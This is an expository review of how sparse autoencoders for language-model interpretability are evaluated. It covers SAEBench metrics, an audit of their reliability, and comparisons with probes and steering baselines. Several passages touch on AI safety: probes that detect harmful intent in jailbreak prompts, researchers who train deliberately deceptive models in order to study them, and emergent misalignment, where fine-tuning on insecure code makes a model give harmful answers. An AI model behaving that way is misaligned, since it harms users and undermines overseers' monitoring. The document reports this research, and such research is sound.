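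$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term that helps keep latents from going dead. Sparsity comes from the BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens.

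Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". An SAE with 1,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", and its female-words latent was off for that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent would normally be in the first group and the "Lily" latent in a later one. The first group has to reconstruct "Lily" without the specific latent, so the general latent has to stay on.

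On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200 they scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and their SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly.

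This is good evidence for Rager's view that reconstruction is not enough, since anyone choosing by the sparsity-fidelity frontier would have rejected the Matryoshka design. But the five wins are not equally convincing, because the design was meant to fix absorption, and SCR and TPP later proved to be the suite's least reliable metrics.

SAEBench also showed that wider dictionaries often separate concepts less well. Going from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability, but worsened absorption and lowered SCR for most architectures. This is probably because wide SAEs split general concepts into narrow ones, so 20 latents cover less of a concept. Raising $N$ did not remove the effect. All the SAEs trained on the same amount of data, so some of the widest may also have been less fully trained.

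Matryoshka was the only architecture that both scored highly on SCR and improved with width. The paper overstates this when it describes Matryoshka as the only architecture that improves at separating concepts as it gets wider. According to the caption of its chart of SCR at different values of $N$, ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although their scores were the lowest.

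### Chanin's audit

In May 2026, Chanin tested how reliable six of SAEBench's evaluations are, using the current version of the suite. One of the six, added later, is a form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption because it diagnoses a single fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

He first ran each evaluation five times on one SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. He then used the spread to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, to be distinguishable from noise.

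| Score | Average of five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N$ = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N$ = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N$ = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP did worst. At $N$ = 10 it averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010. By the same calculation, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04 to be told apart, which is more than the average score.

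Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretability improved steadily. At $N$ = 50 and above, both TPP and SCR fell during training for all four SAEs. At $N$ = 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger of these two declines totals about 0.09 over the measured period, well above the noise between runs.

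This does not directly contradict the rise that Rager and Karvonen had seen. They trained on 200 million tokens and found most of the gain in the first 20 million, whereas Chanin's slopes exclude the first 100 million. Together, the results suggest that the scores rise quickly at first and can then decline gradually while the SAE's reconstruction is still improving. Chanin also argues that the decline at $N$ = 500 would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one, but his analysis of training does not establish this because it excludes the untrained checkpoint.

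A second set of SAEs, made up of four similar Matryoshka variants each trained from three random seeds, tested finer distinctions. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The best variant was different for every seed under SCR at $N$ = 10 and under TPP at $N$ = 10 and 20. This shows that these scores carry little information about small design changes, but not that they are worse than chance, since random choices would also produce three different winners fairly often.

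### Testing the scores against known features

Noise and drift suggest that a score may be unreliable, but only a comparison with known features can show whether it tracks SAE quality. Chanin made this comparison using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Each activation has 768 entries and is a sum of about 34 of 16,384 known feature directions. Many of the features form hierarchies, so that a "dog" feature could be present only if "animal" is, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on language models.

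The main measure of quality matches each latent to a different true feature as closely as possible, then averages the similarity of their directions. Another measure scores how well each latent detects its closest feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, despite reconstructing poorly. This supports SAEBench's most important finding without relying on SCR or TPP, although the artificial data contains the kind of hierarchy Matryoshka SAEs are designed for.

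For the audit, Chanin built artificial versions of the tests and applied them to 35 SAEs of five architectures. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the main measure of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the SAEs rank in the same order on both, and −1 that the order is reversed.

| Score | $N$ = 10 | $N$ = 100 | $N$ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
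| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

For sparse probing of single features, the correlation was +0.70 with one latent and +0.76 with four.

TPP has no good setting of $N$. At $N$ = 10, it rises during training but is unrelated to quality. At $N$ = 500, it tracks quality on artificial data but falls during training on a real model. Even the correlation at 500 is suspect, because TPP did at least as well on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn.

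SCR at $N$ = 10 looks better by comparison, but it failed a simpler test. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations of the most common features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents. In these tests the unwanted cue is one feature or a combination of two, so a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for it, and zeroing ten also removes up to nine other features. With $N$ = 500 the damage would be much greater. The audit does not test this explanation, but it fits what Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, that nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept.

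SCR's correlation with quality also ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so neither extreme is strong evidence.

### How much of SAEBench survives

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. Some of the worst results come from settings SAEBench never recommended, but this is only a partial defence of the metrics. Karvonen and colleagues reported consistent patterns for $N$ from 5 to 50 and warned that these broke down at 500, so SCR's −0.64 can be discounted. But there were also failures at $N$ = 10 and declines at $N$ = 50, both within that range. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting, whereas the SAEBench paper used 20, but this makes little difference because SCR still fell during training at 20 for both BatchTopK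 SAEs.

The criticism also rests on Rager and Karvonen's own standards. They had proposed checking whether scores improve during training, and they had seen an untrained SAE do well on TPP. In the SAEBench paper, TPP scores were also higher for SAEs trained on a model with random weights, though the team cautioned that probes on such a model start from a lower accuracy. These were early signs of trouble with TPP, and it would have been worth re-examining the score before adding it to the suite.

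Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench and helped implement its absorption score, so he had no obvious interest in discrediting the suite. His reruns closely matched the published results for one of the SAEs. But the evidence is limited because the checkpoints come from a single language model, with one training run for each of the four main SAEs, and the artificial data rests on the assumption that every feature is a fixed direction.

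The case against TPP is strong. The case against SCR is somewhat weaker, because at small $N$ the score still gives some information about large differences between SAEs. But a researcher would need several runs and should not use SCR to choose between similar designs.

Sparse probing over 113 datasets is the best replacement in the suite, but it cannot detect when latents have the wrong directions. In another control, Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE's latents, so that each activated at the right times but pointed the wrong way. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scored it the same as the intact SAE, because they use only the latents' activation strengths. SCR dropped from 0.21 to zero, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Anyone who wants to edit a model with an SAE needs a score that detects such damage. RAVEL's combined score is the most promising, as it also has little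 noise and improves with training. However, it cannot be tested on the artificial data, and SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B.

Researchers still use the two criticised scores, SCR and TPP. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026), published six months after the audit, reports them as additional evidence alongside sparse probing. The team trained models on the models' own output for five generations and fine-tuned an SAE to each new model. Reconstruction largely recovered relative to models that had continued training on real text. On Pythia-160M, however, probes using all the latents recovered while probes using only a few remained worse, because the information was still there but had spread over more latents.

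Gupte and colleagues also use a simplified linear autoencoder to show why this can happen. Its reconstruction depends only on $WW^\top$, where the columns of $W$ are the latents' directions. Rotating those directions by a matrix $Q$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, since $(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WW^\top$, but can spread a concept from one latent over many. A real SAE's sparsity limits such rotations, and on Gemma-2-2B the results differed between layers and metrics. The Pythia experiment still supports Rager's case against relying on reconstruction, using the kind of score that did best in the audit.

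## Whether sparse autoencoders are more useful than simpler methods

SAEBench ranks SAEs against one another, but even the top-ranked SAE may not be worth using, because a simpler tool might do the same job better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the suite's tasks, which they kept to cover a wide range of abilities. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method that learns which directions to edit scored 0.87, while good SAEs scored a little over 0.7.

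SAEs beat other ways of splitting up an activation without labels. On SAEBench's probing datasets, a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent is correct about 72 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one that uses a single entry of the activation. Language models also describe latents more accurately than they describe neurons or principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. SAEs mostly do worse than methods that learn from labelled examples, so much of the dispute is about what an SAE offers someone who already knows which concept to look for.

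### Detecting known concepts

A latent's strength is a function of the activation, so an SAE cannot give a classifier any information that the activation lacks. It could still help if its latents match real concepts, because a classifier choosing among a few meaningful latents should need fewer examples and pick up less noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the activation itself.

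The team tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help a hypothetical practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. They chose this test because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

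Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes in harder conditions, where SAEs should have had an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples in one experiment and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent in another. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. In a third experiment, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data is unreliable in that case, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE did not help.

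They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, such as translated text. Logistic regression usually performed better. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The latent did not activate on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad, and a user could not have known this without testing other languages.

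Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using this method raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they let the baseline use all the tokens too, with a probe that learns which ones to attend to. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe a pattern of being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

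This is strong evidence against using current SAEs as a routine aid to classification, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are real concepts. The team points out that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only a little, since logistic regression already works well.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear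 probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the true activation when the test data resembled the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The lost information mattered mainly when conditions changed, which is when a safety monitor needs to work. But the linear probe was so close to perfect that no SAE could have beaten it by much. The experiment shows that SAEs are unnecessary for this task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that are difficult for linear probes.

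Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered the probing study, a negative result on unlearning, and the shortage of successes against good baselines. One success they knew of was an experiment led by Karvonen, in which ablating SAE latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, but they considered such settings niche. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, compelling examples should be easier to find. They gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and turned to other subjects, such as models that researchers train to be deceptive in order to study them.

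They didn't call SAEs useless, and their advice to people who keep working on them is close to Rager's. They recommend spending less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on measuring the faults that limit SAEs in practice. Much of this criticism came from people who had worked on SAEs, including Neel Nanda, who helped supervise SAEBench and is an author of both negative reports.

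### Steering a model

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 0 on any of them scores 0. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods detect the concepts in text.

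| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

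Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering, with only 144 training examples per concept. Linear probes detected concepts well but steered worse than SAEs.

The two SAE rows suggest that the SAEs did poorly at detection largely because their latents were badly labelled. The concepts were descriptions that a language model had written for latents in these same SAEs, which should have helped the SAEs, but many of the descriptions were poor. Using labelled examples to choose each latent instead raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. That only brought SAEs level with counting words, and it did not improve steering.

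Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels improve steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active, and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little apparent influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. When they set these latents to high activations in Gemma-2-9B, the steering scores for several sites were close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting was still better.

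The result shows that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do. The latents selected by Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure steered better than random ones, even under their original descriptions and even when the procedure did not take into account the latents' influence on the output. But the comparison with LoRA is not fair. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which an SAE had a good latent, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses the main practical advantage of an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen see steering less as a product than as a causal check on what a latent represents, which is a more convincing use.

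### Random controls

Other controls test whether an SAE's good scores depend on anything the SAE or the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, so this suggests that automated interpretability scores partly reflect patterns in the text itself.

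Karvonen and colleagues responded with a similar experiment in an appendix to the SAEBench paper. They trained SAEs on Pythia-1B before and after its training. The SAEs on the trained model were much better at sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. This supports some of the suite's metrics but largely confirms the worry about automated interpretability. But even the gap in sparse probing is hard to interpret, because an ordinary probe on the full activation was also more accurate on the trained model (94 percent against 84).

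Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate each latent, stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched normal ones on Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL.

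These numbers are less damaging than they look, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is easily enough to represent a concept.

The fully frozen versions are the better test, and their results are mixed. One with random directions scored 0.70 on sparse probing at an L0 of 225, the same as a normal SAE. With more than 70,000 latents, some will track almost any concept. But on RAVEL that version scored 0.57 to 0.62, while normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. The frozen versions also explained only about 60 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent for a normal SAE. Learned directions therefore matter for editing and reconstruction,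 though less than one might expect. The team presents these controls as a minimum check that a new SAE design should clearly beat, not as a verdict against SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. The artificial activations had only 100 entries, so the features were far more crowded than in most simulations of this kind, and the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. Still, Rager and his co-authors had warned about this gap between reconstruction and recovery.

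### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

The probing and steering tests all start with a concept that someone has already named. This favours supervised methods, which can use labels for that concept directly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance. Someone investigating why a model behaves strangely often doesn't know which concept matters, and an SAE provides thousands of candidates without needing labels. On this view, SAEs are a tool for forming hypotheses, and a researcher could switch to a linear probe after using an SAE to find a candidate concept.

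In the DeepMind project, an SAE helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. They had taken their harmful prompts from one dataset and their harmless ones from another. One of the latents that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main experiment. The linear probe's excellent score on new data may therefore be partly due to the SAE, and the team doubts that they would have noticed the problem through linear probing alone.

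Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences but drew a less favourable conclusion. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responds to full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The team later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it too was most active on punctuation, so a simpler method could have revealed this flaw in the dataset.

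In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with labels that turned out to be wrong. Three language models voting together rejected about a quarter of the labels. The team found many of the same errors using logistic regression. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but about equally accurate overall, so it must have done worse on the rest.

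These replications show that SAEs were not strictly necessary, but the team already knew what to look for when it tried the simpler method, so finding the problems without SAEs might have taken longer. An ordinary probe also gives a single direction, which may mix several cues, while an SAE can list them separately. A fair test would be to hide flaws in models or datasets and compare how often and how quickly people find them with and without SAEs. SHIFT was initially a step toward such a test, but its gender cue was too easy to find and remove by deleting words.

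Casademunt, Juang, Karvonen, Marks, Nanda and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea behind SHIFT to a problem that is harder to solve by editing the data. In their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, a researcher inspects directions in a model's activations, picks those that represent unwanted concepts, and removes them throughout fine-tuning. One test used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data. This is a better case for interpretability than Bias in Bios, because the researcher needs no examples of the desired behaviour outside the training task. It only partly supports SAEs, because the team also found useful directions with principal component analysis, a much simpler technique.

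### Rager's work on structure over time

Rager has not given up on SAEs, though he hasn't defended them against every baseline. In later work on which he is a joint first author, he, Lubana and colleagues attribute some of SAEs' problems to the assumption that each token is independent of those before it.

The usual training loss adds up a sparsity penalty $\mathcal{R}(z_t)$ for each token, where $z_t$ is the list of latent strengths at token $t$. In statistical terms, minimising such a penalty amounts to assuming in advance that some lists of strengths are more likely than others:

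$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_t)}$$

The probability of the whole sequence is a product of separate terms, one per token, so the tokens are independent. It also implies that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

A language model's activations are not independent across tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that activations become more complex as a text goes on, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current one. An SAE that assumes independence can still capture context, since each activation already contains some. But the loss does not reward the SAE for representing a lasting fact, such as who is speaking, in the same way from one token to the next.

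Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, describes each activation $x_t$ with two codes that share one dictionary $D$:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

The predictive code $z_{p,t}$ is a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. An attention mechanism sets the weights based on how relevant each earlier token is to the current activation. An ordinary SAE then encodes the rest of the activation as the novel code $z_{n,t}$. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so the predictive code can use any number of latents.

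The team compared these codes with standard SAEs in four settings:

- In 50 short stories with clear scene changes, the predictive codes of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word.
- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is unexpectedly a verb, the predictive code related the subject to the verb much as it did in the unambiguous "The sailors man the boat". The SAE codes varied a lot between the two versions.
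- In a list of words generated by a random walk on a hidden graph, the predictive code recovered the shape of the graph. Replacing the code for one word with that for another changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, while the other codes allowed no such edits.
- In conversations, only the predictive code clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. It also traced a much smoother path through each conversation.

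Some of this smoothness comes from the design. Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same history, so any average over that history will change slowly. A running average of ordinary SAE latents would also be smooth, so it would be a useful baseline. The result for ambiguous sentences has a similar weakness, because a code that responds little to the current word would also look stable. The match with story events is harder to explain this way, since averaging alone would not put the boundaries in the right places.

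The work adds a new standard to Rager's earlier one of usefulness in a task, namely whether a method's assumptions fit the way language unfolds over time. Of the four tests, only the edits to the graph come close to a task someone might want done, and they worked for fewer than half of the words. A simple plot of the activations' first two principal components also shows the graph, so the new method wasn't needed to find it.

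The new standard might still help explain some of the SAEs' failures. Harmful intent is usually a property of a whole request rather than any one word, so it may be the kind of slowly changing concept that standard SAEs represent badly. Neither team tested this, but researchers could compare a probe on the predictive code with the linear probe that did so well at DeepMind. Lubana and colleagues describe their method as an early example that they have not tuned much. Training sometimes failed on Llama models until they changed how the novel code enforces sparsity, and the predictive code was no longer dominant in a late layer of Llama. They suggest that standard SAEs may suit such layers better, because the model may have discarded unneeded context by the time it nears its output.
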